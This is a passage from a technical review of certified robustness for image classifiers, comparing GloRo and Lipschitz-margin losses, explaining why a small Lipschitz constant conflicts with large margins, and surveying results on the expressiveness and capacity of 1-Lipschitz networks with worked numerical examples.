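where K is now the pairwise constant. The last term is the one from form B with a logistic loss, and e^(−M(x)) is left over from ordinary cross-entropy. If the image is misclassified, ⊥ lies exactly εK above the true logit. Raising the true logit then raises ⊥ by the same amount, and only a smaller K can reduce the gap between them.

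Leino and colleagues got better results with a variant modelled on TRADES, an adversarial training method that treats correct predictions and stable predictions as separate goals. Its loss is

cross-entropy of the original network + λ · D_KL(extended network ‖ original network).

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The second term doesn't use the true label, and it penalizes any probability that ⊥ takes from the predicted class. TRADES relies on attacks and so underestimates the worst case, whereas ⊥ overestimates it. The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. It was 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and rose from 1.2 to 10 during training on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

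The table gives the results from 2021, with certified accuracies for Lipschitz-margin training that Leino and colleagues took from the literature.

| Test set and radius | GloRo, accuracy | GloRo, under attack | GloRo, certified | Lipschitz-margin training, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% | – |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 38.1% |
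| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% | – |

GloRo certifies at least 20 percentage points more than Lipschitz-margin training in both direct comparisons, but the loss may not be the only reason. Leino and colleagues warn that the figures are only roughly comparable because architectures and data preparation differ. Their networks also replace ReLU with the MinMax activation, which sorts values in pairs, and this change alone added several percentage points. But MinMax can't account for the whole gap on CIFAR-10, because GloRo with ReLU still matched or beat a competing method that certified 51.3%.

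The CIFAR-10 result was close to the best of its time. Leino and colleagues learned only after finishing their work that a 1-Lipschitz network from 2019 had reached 58.7%, and by 2023 Losch and colleagues listed one with 65.8%. GloRo's speed was a clearer advantage. It certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours.

### One image through both losses

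Suppose an image has logits (3.0, 2.0, 0.5), the first class is the true one, and the target radius is ε = 0.5. Let the Lipschitz constant of the whole logit vector be K = 2, and let the pairwise constants be 2.4 between classes 1 and 2 and 2.8 between classes 1 and 3. The logit margin is 1.0. The certified radius is 1.0/(√2·2) = 0.35 with the general formula and 1.0/2.4 = 0.42 with the pairwise constants, both below the target.

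Lipschitz-margin training adds √2·0.5·2 = 1.41 to both wrong logits. For GloRo, class 2 could reach 2.0 + 0.5·2.4 = 3.2 and class 3 could reach 0.5 + 0.5·2.8 = 1.9, so the extra logit is the larger value, 3.2.

| Loss | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 | ⊥ | Value of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | – | 0.37 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 3.0 | 3.41 | 1.91 | – | 1.05 |
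| GloRo | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.98 |

In both methods, another logit now exceeds the true class's, and the loss more than doubles. With the stabilizing factor, Lipschitz-margin training adds only 1.0 to the wrong logits, so class 2 ties with class 1 at 3.0 and the loss is 0.80.

The two methods treat class 3 differently. The boundary with class 3 is at least 2.5/2.8 = 0.89 away, well beyond the target. Lipschitz-margin training still raises the class 3 logit, which multiplies its term in the softmax sum by e^1.41, or about 4. GloRo does not change this logit, because only the most threatening rival determines ⊥. Leino and colleagues count this as an advantage of their loss.

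Now suppose training halves all the Lipschitz constants while the logits at this image stay the same. Lipschitz-margin training adds only 0.71, and its loss falls to 0.65. GloRo's extra logit drops to 2.6, and its loss falls to 0.75. The certified radius is now 0.71 with the general formula and 0.83 with the pairwise constants. Both are well above the target of 0.5, but neither loss is zero, so training continues to push the image further from the boundary, whereas a hinge of form B or C would have stopped once the radius reached 0.5.

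### Estimating the margin without a global bound

Other large-margin methods for networks avoid a global Lipschitz constant because it can be much larger than the slope near any real image. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) argue for this approach in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, on the grounds that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and changes sharply between classes. These sharp transitions determine the classifier's global constant, even though they may lie far from the data.

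Their guarantee uses the steepest slope near the image instead. Let S(R) be the largest value of ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖ within distance R of x, where c is the predicted class, j is a rival and ∇f_c is the gradient of a logit with respect to the input. The rival cannot overtake class c within a distance of

min(R, (f_c(x) − f_j(x))/S(R)).

The limit R is necessary because S(R) does not bound the slope outside the ball. The guaranteed radius is the largest value of this expression over all R, using the rival class that gives the smallest value at each R. For example, suppose the logit gap is 1 and S(R) = 1 + 2R. At R = 0.5 the slope is at most 2, so the guaranteed distance is 0.5. At R = 1 the slope can be as high as 3, so the guaranteed distance is only 0.33, while a ball of radius 0.3 cannot guarantee more than 0.3. If the slope reaches 10 far from the input, the global Lipschitz constant guarantees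 at most 0.1.

In networks with one hidden layer, the local guarantees were on average 1.4 to 8 times as large as the global ones, depending on the dataset and the regularization. Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global constants would be too coarse for deep networks, which was reasonable for networks trained without regard to the global bound. GloRo later reached 58.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.3% for a method that used local bounds in both training and certification. Leino and colleagues also prove that a global constant can in principle certify any finite set of points that a local one can.

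To make the local guarantee larger, Hein and Andriushchenko add a Cross-Lipschitz regularizer to the cross-entropy loss. It is the average of

‖∇f_l(x) − ∇f_m(x)‖²

over all training images x and all pairs of classes l and m. Like the pairwise constants, it ignores changes that all logits share. It resembles the penalty in form A, but it measures slopes only at the training images, so a low value does not guarantee any distance. The guarantee comes from bounding S(R) separately after training. They worked out this bound for Gaussian-kernel classifiers and networks with one hidden layer, and the computation grows rapidly with more layers.

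For deep networks, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, replace the bound with an estimate. They approximate each logit by a straight line through its value and slope at x, which gives the distance to the boundary with class j as |f_y(x) − f_j(x)|/‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖. Their loss for this rival is

max(0, ε − (f_y(x) − f_j(x))/‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖).

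This is form C with K replaced by the slope at a single point. For a linear classifier, the estimate equals the exact SVM distance.

The linear estimate can be far too large when the classifier is curved. Suppose the score is f(t) = 1 − t² for inputs t between −1 and 1. At t = 0.1 the score is 0.99 and the slope has size 0.2, so dividing the score by the slope gives an estimated distance of 4.95. The true distance is 0.9, because the score reaches zero at t = 1. The Lipschitz constant on this interval is 2, which gives a certified radius of 0.495. This radius is almost half too small, but it is still a valid lower bound on the distance, which the linear estimate is not because it is more than five times too large.

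To save memory and computation, Elsayed and colleagues treat the slope in the denominator as a constant when they compute each weight update. Each update therefore raises the logit gap without directly reducing the slope, which is recomputed for the next update. They also apply the loss to hidden layers, measuring distances between the outputs of those layers. On MNIST, adding these hidden-layer margins protected better against attacks than a margin in input space alone. On ImageNet, their network kept 44% accuracy under a one-step attack of size 0.1, compared with 33% for a network trained with cross-entropy. They tested only this attack and its iterated version, so a stronger attack could have reduced accuracy further. Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that a small gradient at the input can give a false sense of security.

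In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) use attacks to estimate each image's distance to the decision boundary. Their max-margin adversarial training searches for the shortest perturbation that changes an image's label, then minimizes the loss at that point on the boundary, which moves the boundary away from the image. Each image gets its own perturbation size ε, equal to its current estimated margin, whereas standard adversarial training uses the same ε for every image. They tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

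MMA training provides no guarantee either. An attack that succeeds at distance 0.8 proves that the input-space margin is at most 0.8, but a better attack might succeed at 0.3. Losch and colleagues accept that adversarial training can count as a large-margin method, but they exclude it from certified robustness because it provides no guarantee.

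## Why do a small Lipschitz constant and a large margin pull against each other?

A small Lipschitz constant K does not by itself guarantee a large distance in input space, because rescaling a network's outputs changes the scores and K by the same factor. Requiring the network to be 1-Lipschitz rules out such rescaling, but Brau and colleagues point out that its certificates, though correct, will be close to zero if training ignores the margin.

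Training therefore has to keep K low and the scores of different classes far apart, and these aims conflict. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their scores can differ by at most K·d, so lowering K reduces the largest output margin that two neighbouring inputs can have.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses a separate loss for each aim. An ordinary classification loss separates the classes, and a Lipschitz loss penalizes features that lie further apart than a chosen constant allows. On all three datasets, a smaller constant left a larger Lipschitz loss at the end of training. The paper suggests that the two losses oppose each other. Moving all features to a single point would remove the Lipschitz loss, but the classifier could not tell the classes apart.

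In Lipschitz-margin training and GloRo, both forces act on K within a single logistic loss.

### The Lipschitz constant as a learned inverse temperature

With f = K·g, the logistic loss with offset εK becomes

log(1 + e^(−K·(y·g(x) − ε))).

K multiplies the excess distance, so it acts as an inverse temperature. The normalised score g determines the decision boundary and every certified radius, while K determines how steeply the loss changes when a sample misses or exceeds its target. Users normally choose an inverse temperature, but here it is learned along with the weights. The following argument is derived from this formula and is not a result reported in the literature.

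With g fixed, the slope of the loss with respect to K for a sample with excess distance e is −e·h(−K·e), where h is the logistic function. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes K up for samples that meet the target and down for samples that miss it.

Suppose ten samples each have an excess distance of either +0.1 or −0.1. The two forces balance when

e^(0.1·K) = (number that meet the target)/(number that miss it).

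With one miss the ratio is 9, so K = 10·log 9 = 22. With three misses K is 8.5. With five misses K is 0, so the score is the same for every input. With no misses K has no upper limit, because a steeper network always has a lower loss.

At K = 22 the logistic function gives a sample with excess distance +0.1 a probability of 0.9, and nine of the ten samples do meet the target. In this example, K settles where the probability is calibrated, meaning that it equals the share of samples that succeed. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this connection. A common way to calibrate a finished network is to divide its logits by a constant T, which also divides K by T. After each pass through the training data, *LiST* finds the best T on held-out images and divides the network's Lipschitz bound by it. From four different starting values, the bound first rose and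 then fell to the same final value. The balance is similar to the one above, but it depends on correct predictions for held-out images instead of targets met in training.

Ordinary cross-entropy is the case ε = 0, in which every correctly classified sample meets its target. Once a network classifies its whole training set correctly, the loss does nothing to limit K. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Pay attention to your loss* that K must grow without limit if the cross-entropy of an unconstrained network approaches zero. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. Leino and colleagues report a bound on K of about 12 million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with 15.8 for a GloRo network, which is trained with an offset.

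### Does GloRo's extra logit change the balance?

GloRo's formula is different, but K still rises for samples well beyond the target and falls for samples well short of it. In a two-class problem with pairwise constant K, a correctly classified sample at certified distance u has the loss

log(1 + e^(−K·u) + e^(−K·(u − ε))).

Setting the slope with respect to K to zero gives the distance at which the direction changes:

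u = ε/(1 + e^(−εK)).

A correctly classified sample pushes K up if it lies beyond this distance from the boundary, and down if it lies closer. The distance is between ε/2, when K is close to zero, and ε, when K is large. With K = 15.8 and a target of ε = 36/255 = 0.141, it is 0.127, so a sample that falls just short of the target still pushes K up slightly. A misclassified sample always pushes K down, because its loss at a distance v on the wrong side of the boundary is log(1 + e^(K·v) + e^(εK)), and both exponential terms grow with K.

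The table compares the two losses for ten correctly classified samples, with a target certified distance of 0.5. Samples that meet the target have a distance of 0.6, and those that miss it have 0.4. The GloRo column uses plain cross-entropy on the extended logits, without the TRADES-like term.

| Samples that miss the target | Best K, logistic loss with offset εK | Best K, GloRo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit |
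| 1 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.7 |

The two losses barely differ when few samples fall short of the target. When many do, GloRo keeps K higher because its loss retains the ordinary cross-entropy term e^(−K·u), which is smaller for correctly classified samples even if they miss the target.

The stabilizing factor in Lipschitz-margin training also weakens the downward pressure on the network's overall scale. When the factor reduces a sample's offset to equal its logit margin, rescaling the whole network changes both by the same amount, so it has no first-order effect on the loss. Only misclassified samples still push the scale down. This may be one reason why Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the factor stabilized training.

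### A target that is too large

Raising ε lowers every sample's excess distance, y·g(x) − ε, by the same amount. For a fixed g, the logistic loss is a convex function of K, and its slope at K = 0 is minus half the average excess distance. The best K is therefore zero exactly when the average of y·g(x) is at most ε.

Take the ten samples with one miss, so that nine have a certified distance of 0.6 and one has 0.4.

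| Target ε | Excess distance of the nine | Excess distance of the one | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | no limit |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 23.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 22.0 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 16.3 |
| 0.58 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0 |

As the target grows, K falls slowly at first and then sharply. At a target of 0.58, nine of the ten samples still meet it, but the tenth falls short by as much as the other nine combined exceed it. With GloRo's loss, K stays above zero at larger targets. If every sample is classified correctly, the best K reaches zero only when the average certified distance is at most half the target, which here means a target of at least 1.16.

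So far g has stayed fixed, and changing K alone cannot move the decision boundary. In training g changes too, and K affects which g has the lowest loss. When K is small, the loss of a sample with excess distance e is approximately

log 2 − K·e/2.

In the limit of small K, the loss is a straight line, so an extra 0.01 of distance lowers it equally for a sample that has just missed its target and for one far beyond it. Training then mainly increases the average distance instead of helping the samples that fall short. Béthune and colleagues analyse the same limit in 1-Lipschitz networks, where a low inverse temperature has the effect of a small K. They show that the best function in this limit maximizes the average signed certificate, which counts a misclassified sample's certificate as negative. They also prove that such a function can misclassify almost half of all inputs even when the classes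 don't overlap.

A large target can thus start a cycle in which many samples miss it, K falls, the loss gives those samples less priority, and they continue to miss. Losch and colleagues got a result consistent with this when they trained seven-layer GloRo networks with several targets on two moons, a set of artificial points in the plane whose two classes form interlocking crescents. As the target grew, the Lipschitz constant fell and the boundary became smoother. For targets larger than the data allowed, the boundary was almost a straight line.

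### A loss of fixed width

A second effect appears when K cannot change. Suppose two points from opposite classes are 0.3 apart and the classifier has K = 1. Their scores can differ by at most 0.3, so the best balanced scores are +0.15 and −0.15. The cross-entropy loss is then

log(1 + e^(−0.15)) = 0.62

for each point. A coin flip would have a loss of 0.69. Yet this classifier makes no mistakes, and both of its certified radii are 0.15, the largest that two points this close can share. Its loss is high only because the logistic function has a fixed width and treats a score of 0.15 as a probability of 54%. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives a loss of about 0.0000003 and leaves the boundary and both radii where they were.

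The high loss does no harm with only two points, but with more points it can put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose ten negative samples lie at −0.15 on a line, one positive sample lies at 0.15, and nine more positive samples lie at 1. A boundary at 0 would classify all twenty correctly, and each would be at least 0.15 away from it. For these samples, the 1-Lipschitz score with the lowest cross-entropy has the form x − b, where b is the position of the boundary. The table gives the b that minimizes the cross-entropy for different values of the inverse temperature s.

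| s | Best boundary | Signed distance of the positive sample at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | −0.23 |
| 5 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

At the usual setting of s = 1, the classifier misclassifies the nearest positive sample. Each sample exerts a force on the boundary proportional to h(−s·y·g(x)). With the boundary at 0, h is 0.46 for the positive sample at 0.15 and 0.27 for each of the nine at 1. Together, the nine exert more than five times the force of the near one, although they are already well beyond any reasonable target. The boundary therefore ends up roughly midway between the class averages, −0.15 and 0.915. At s = 100, the distant samples have practically no influence, and the boundary lies close to the midpoint between the nearest samples of opposite classes, as it would in an SVM.

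Points far from the boundary keep influencing the fit because the logistic function is still nearly linear at their scores. Points near the boundary can stay inside the margin, or even on the wrong side, because moving them would reduce their loss by less than it would increase the loss on other points. A hinge loss with a small target avoids this problem because points beyond the target don't affect the fit.

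Training with a different K therefore has a different effect from rescaling the network afterwards. When Chiron and colleagues trained networks with different fixed Lipschitz constants, a constant of about 32 gave the best calibrated probabilities. When they instead trained a 1-Lipschitz network and then multiplied its logits by a constant, the best factor was only about 1.85. The two numbers would agree if K changed only the scale. They attribute the difference mainly to the 1-Lipschitz network being much less accurate, so that high confidence would not have been justified.

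A low Lipschitz constant K can also force a network to be underconfident. If the true probability of a class drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a short distance, the network's score cannot change fast enough to match, and its predicted probabilities stay too close to even.

### Three conflicts

A small K and a large margin conflict in three separate ways, which involve the scale of the outputs, the positions of the samples and the capacity of the network.

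The conflict over output scale can be removed. Two points with scores of ±0.15 have a high loss only because the logistic function is too wide for them, and a larger inverse temperature corrects this without reducing any certified radius. Chiron and colleagues therefore treat the inverse temperature s and the Lipschitz constant K as one setting, and replace the temperature in the loss with an adjustable K. The two matter through their product s·K, which is the maximum rate at which the argument of the logistic function can change with distance in input space.

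Large margins at different samples can conflict. Two points 0.3 apart with different labels cannot both be more than 0.15 from the boundary, whatever the loss, the network or the value of K. Leino and colleagues prove more generally that if a classifier gives two inputs different labels and its prediction is constant within a distance ε of each, the inputs must be more than 2ε apart. For the two-point training set, the best K is unlimited if the target distance is below 0.15 and zero if it is above.

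The soft-margin SVM has the same conflict, but its user sets the penalty for violations through the constant C. In the logistic loss with offset εK, a sample that misses its target by a large input distance m adds about K·m to the loss. K is therefore the penalty per unit of distance, and training can reduce the loss by lowering K. A later loss by Losch and colleagues lets the user set this penalty to a fixed value.

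How often the conflict arises depends on the target. According to research that Béthune and colleagues cite, the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are separable, so every training image could in principle meet a sufficiently small target. Trained networks do much worse. GloRo's best CIFAR-10 network failed to certify a correct prediction for more than 40% of the test images, even at a radius of 36/255. Incompatible training samples alone probably don't explain so many failures.

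Researchers disagree about whether a network with a small K has enough capacity to represent the boundary that the data require. Losch and colleagues argue that it may not, and cite a theorem that bounds the complexity of a two-layer network by a quantity proportional to K. They acknowledge that this is only an upper bound and rely on their experiments for support. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* also argues from complexity, with a theorem that low capacity raises the lower bound on the margin loss. Béthune and colleagues argue instead that the constraint rules out no boundary, because dividing any network by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same decision boundary.

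These claims conflict less than they appear to, because a complexity bound of this kind limits a network's output margin, which depends on the scale of its outputs. If two points from opposite classes are 0.3 apart, a network with K = 1 can't score them +1 and −1, but it can still classify both correctly. If the required output margin shrinks in proportion to K, the bound applies to distances in input space, which rescaling the outputs doesn't affect.

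### Two claims about the cause

Losch and colleagues give two reasons why Lipschitz margin losses reduce accuracy. These losses do not adjust to the "shrinking output distribution" that results from minimizing the Lipschitz constant K, so they leave samples inside the margin. A K that is too low also makes the decision function overly smooth.

The first explanation fits networks with a fixed K. In the same paper, Losch and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks on two moons with three depths and three settings of a margin parameter. None certified more than 90% of the samples, although all of them could have met the target. They report a Lipschitz constant of 2.0 for these networks because of how the last layer is normalized. If this constant bounds the difference between the two logits, samples of opposite classes 0.3 apart can reach scores of only ±0.3, and the cross-entropy of each cannot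 fall below 0.55, so the loss is much too wide for the data.

The explanation needs a correction for GloRo, because its K is free to rise. The fixed width of the logistic function therefore does not fix the width of the loss in input space. If someone multiplies the outputs by s inside the loss, training can divide K by s and keep the product the same. Losch and colleagues varied s on CIFAR-10 and say that training compensates for it. The Lipschitz constant of the network and loss together did not change, and accuracy changed little or not at all. This result is good evidence that K acts as a learned inverse temperature, and it means that the usual choice of s = 1 cannot be what limits GloRo.

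The hinge loss max(0, εK − y·f(x)) requires what the paper calls "strict minimization of K", but not all margin losses do. A logistic loss doesn't, because the samples beyond the target push K up.

The second explanation confuses the steepness of the score, which rescaling changes, with the shape of the boundary, which it does not. The constant that Losch and colleagues relate to smoothness avoids this ambiguity, because it includes the logistic function and therefore measures how quickly the predicted probability can change with the input. (They give it as 1/σ, where σ is the width of the logistic function in units of input distance. In the binary case the exact bound is a quarter of that, since the logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, the value that Tsuzuku and colleagues list. The factor of four is the same for every binary network, so it doesn't affect comparisons.)

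The two-moons experiment helps to separate the effect of the loss from that of the network's capacity. Losch and colleagues generated the points so that a target of 0.15 was just achievable. At this target, GloRo failed to certify some samples and learned a smoother boundary than the data required. Losch and colleagues' own loss, with its steepness set high, certified every sample with the same seven-layer architecture. Dividing that network's outputs by a large constant would make its K as small as desired without changing its boundary. A network with this architecture and a small K can therefore certify every sample, so GloRo's smooth boundary must have come from its training.

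The balance at fixed g does not fully explain this failure. Once a network has found a function that meets every target, K should rise without limit and the loss should approach its lowest value. GloRo's networks apparently never reached such a function. One possible reason is that many samples miss their targets early in training, which lowers K before the boundary has taken shape. A low K then weakens the pressure to correct the boundary, so the misses continue. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

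The two moons dataset has only two dimensions, and the network trained on it was large enough for the task. The result doesn't show that a network of norm-limited layers can learn an equally good boundary for photographs, even if a suitable 1-Lipschitz function exists.

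## Does a small Lipschitz constant limit what a network can classify?

Dividing a network by its Lipschitz constant leaves its decision boundary unchanged. Béthune and colleagues use this rescaling argument against the belief that 1-Lipschitz networks are less expressive than ordinary ones. They quote Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), *Limitations of the Lipschitz Constant as a Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, as an example of that belief. The two papers address partly different subjects, since the rescaling argument concerns functions and their true Lipschitz constants, whereas Huster and colleagues examine networks whose constant is bounded layer by layer.

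### Any boundary between separated classes

Béthune and colleagues also build a 1-Lipschitz function f directly from any binary classifier whose two classes are closed sets, meaning that each contains all its limit points (Proposition 1). The sign of f gives the classifier's label at every input, and the gradient of f has length 1 almost everywhere.

This function is the signed distance to the boundary, where the boundary consists of all points equally far from both classes. Its absolute value is the distance from x to the nearest boundary point, and its sign depends on the side. To see that it is 1-Lipschitz, take two points x and x′ on the positive side and let z be the boundary point nearest to x′. Then

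f(x) ≤ ‖x − z‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − z‖ = ‖x − x′‖ + f(x′),

so the scores differ by at most ‖x − x′‖. If the points lie on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, and their two distances to the boundary add up to at most the length of that line. The certified radius |f(x)| equals the true distance, so no classifier with the same boundary can have larger certificates.

The condition on closed sets is restrictive because two disjoint, nonempty closed sets cannot together fill a connected region, such as the cube of all possible images. The proposition therefore applies to data with a gap between the classes, where inputs in the gap have no label.

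If there is a gap between the classes, a 1-Lipschitz network can classify every input correctly (Béthune and colleagues' Corollary 1). This result relies on a theorem that 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, including the signed distance to the boundary midway between the classes. If the classes are 0.3 apart, this signed distance has an absolute value of at least 0.15 at every sample. A 1-Lipschitz network that approximates it to within 0.01 therefore classifies every sample correctly and certifies a radius of at least 0.14 around each one.

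Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on the outline of a Koch snowflake to show how intricate the boundary can be. The snowflake is built by repeatedly adding smaller triangles to the edges of a triangle. They stopped after four rounds and used 160,000 pixels for training. The network reproduced the jagged outline closely. But the task had only two dimensions, and they gave the network the true distance to the outline at every pixel, whereas a classifier normally gets only labels.

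### One global constant for a finite set

Leino and colleagues use a similar construction to defend using global Lipschitz constants instead of local ones, which bound the slope only within distance ε of each input. Their Theorem 3 says that if local constants are enough to certify a binary classifier at radius ε on every input in a finite set S, then there is another function that makes the same predictions on S and can be certified at radius ε on all of S with a single global constant.

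Two inputs in S with different labels are more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would need both labels. The proof divides the space into Voronoi cells, one for each input in S, where each cell contains the points closer to its input than to any other input in S. The walls between cells whose inputs have different labels form the decision boundary. The new function g is the signed distance to the nearest of these walls, so it has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A point on a wall is equally far from the inputs on either side, so both inputs are more than ε from the wall. Hence |g| exceeds ε on all of S.

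For example, suppose the inputs 0 and 3 on a line are positive and the input 1 is negative. The decision boundary consists of the points 0.5 and 2, and g(0) = 0.5, g(1) = −0.5 and g(3) = 1.

This g is again a nearest-neighbour classifier. It agrees with the original classifier on S but may disagree anywhere else, so the theorem does not mean that a global constant certifies new images equally well. Leino and colleagues caution that training may not find such a function, and that even if it does, the product of layer norms may be too loose a bound to certify the inputs.

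### ReLU layers lose slope

The second reservation is the one that Huster and colleagues develop. They show that ReLU networks with norm-limited layers cannot represent even the absolute value |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The usual way to build it from ReLUs is

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and the last layer adds the two results. Each layer has norm √2, so the layer-wise bound is 2, twice the true constant. Dividing each layer by √2 lowers the bound to 1 but turns the function into |x|/2. Halving the bias as well keeps the boundary of a classifier with the score |x| − 1 at x = ±1, but the certified radius at every input is then half the true distance to it.

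Slope is lost because, at every x, one of the two ReLUs outputs zero and blocks half of the signal. This gradient-norm loss can accumulate with depth. If the bound is kept at 1, a network that folds its input ten times in this way has a slope of only 1/1,024.

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) consider networks with a single output, layers of spectral norm at most 1, and an activation that acts on each value separately, never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz. They prove that any such network whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere is linear. The signed distance to a decision boundary has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, so these networks can represent it exactly only if the boundary is a single hyperplane.

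### Sorting and residual layers

Their remedy is GroupSort, an activation that divides the values in a layer into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is the MinMax activation that GloRo uses. Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. To compute |x|, the first layer produces the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). Sorting changes this to (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2. The output is |x|, and both layers have norm 1.

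Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on a closed, bounded region. Their proof adapts the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximating continuous functions. A set of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all the others if it passes two tests:

- For any two functions in the set, their pointwise maximum and minimum are also in the set.
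- For any two points, some function in the set takes any chosen pair of values there, as long as the values differ by no more than the distance between the points.

Sorting provides the maximum and minimum directly. However, the theorem does not cover the networks people usually train, because it limits the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of a hidden layer's weight matrix, while most 1-Lipschitz networks limit the spectral norm. Brau and colleagues caution that the result does not immediately extend to the Euclidean setting. The networks in Béthune and colleagues' experiments have orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve Euclidean length but can have large absolute row sums.

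A later result shows that ReLU itself was not the obstacle. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. Their layers have the form

x − τ·Wᵀ·ReLU(W·x + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖².

Wherever the layer is differentiable, its Jacobian is I − τ·WᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope has absolute value 1 everywhere except at 0.

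The same kind of layer can sort. Applied to a pair (f, g) with W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2, it gives

(f + ReLU(g − f), g − ReLU(g − f)) = (max(f, g), min(f, g)),

which is exactly what MinMax does. Murari and colleagues use this step to pass the first of the two tests, and they conclude that their networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed, bounded region.

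This density theorem allows unlimited width and depth. It does not limit the norm of the first layer and requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz. The product of the layer norms therefore may not certify that the network is 1-Lipschitz, and Murari and colleagues acknowledge that this causes problems in practice. Their second theorem adds norm-limited linear maps between the residual layers and gives the same result with a fixed width and a simple constraint on every layer.

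The multiclass case is less clear. Murari and colleagues state that a lemma extends their result to functions with several outputs, but Brau and colleagues describe that case as unknown. Using a separate network for each logit would avoid the question, because the theorem for one output applies to each network. But the difference between two such logits can change at rate 2, instead of √2 for a single network with several outputs, which lowers the guaranteed radius by about 30%.

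None of these theorems limits the size of the network that a given boundary needs, or shows that gradient descent will find its weights.

### Memorizing random labels

To test the capacity of 1-Lipschitz networks, Béthune and colleagues trained one on labels with no pattern. They gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. A simple 1-Lipschitz network with two hidden layers of 1,024 values each reached 99.96% accuracy on these labels.

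The network also certified many of the training images, though the number depended on the loss. With cross-entropy at a high inverse temperature, it predicted the assigned label with a certified radius of at least 36/255 for 38% of them, and of at least 72/255 for 2%. A hinge loss with a margin of 36/255, combined with a weaker term that rewards larger certificates, raised these shares to 91% and 19%. On validation images, accuracy was 1%, the same as guessing, and certified accuracy was zero.

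A Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore did not prevent this network from memorizing 50,000 arbitrary labels, most with the smallest commonly used radius. Béthune and colleagues explain this result in terms of nearest neighbours. For a given set of labels, every image can have a radius of half its distance to the closest image with a different label, so the learned boundary is probably similar to that of a nearest-neighbour classifier.

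The set of all 1-Lipschitz functions is far less limited than this. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. Béthune and colleagues bound it for 1-Lipschitz functions whose score must have an absolute value of at least m at each point. In n dimensions, their bounds grow as (1/m)ⁿ. For m = 36/255 and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, the VC dimension is more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, because that many points fit into the unit cube at least 2m apart.

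A 1-Lipschitz network can still overfit images at these radii. The one trained by Béthune and colleagues certified 91% of its training set but no validation images. They infer from the finite VC dimension that such a network can be as large as desired without a risk of overfitting, provided that the margin is well chosen. This is too optimistic, because a finite VC dimension only guarantees that training and test error converge with enough data, and 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ is too large to give a useful estimate of how much data that takes.

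### Capacity at a given margin

Arguments for a limit usually rest on Rademacher complexity, which von Luxburg and Bousquet's bound also contains. For a set H and inputs x₁ to x_n it is

R = the average over random signs σᵢ = ±1 of the largest value of (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σ_n h(x_n))/n,

where the largest value is over all functions h in H. If R is small, no function in H can fit noise well, and training error is a good guide to test error.

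For a classifier, the result depends on the required margin as well as on K. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, bound a network's test error by the share of training samples with a logit margin below γ, plus a term that grows with

(product of the layers' spectral norms)/γ.

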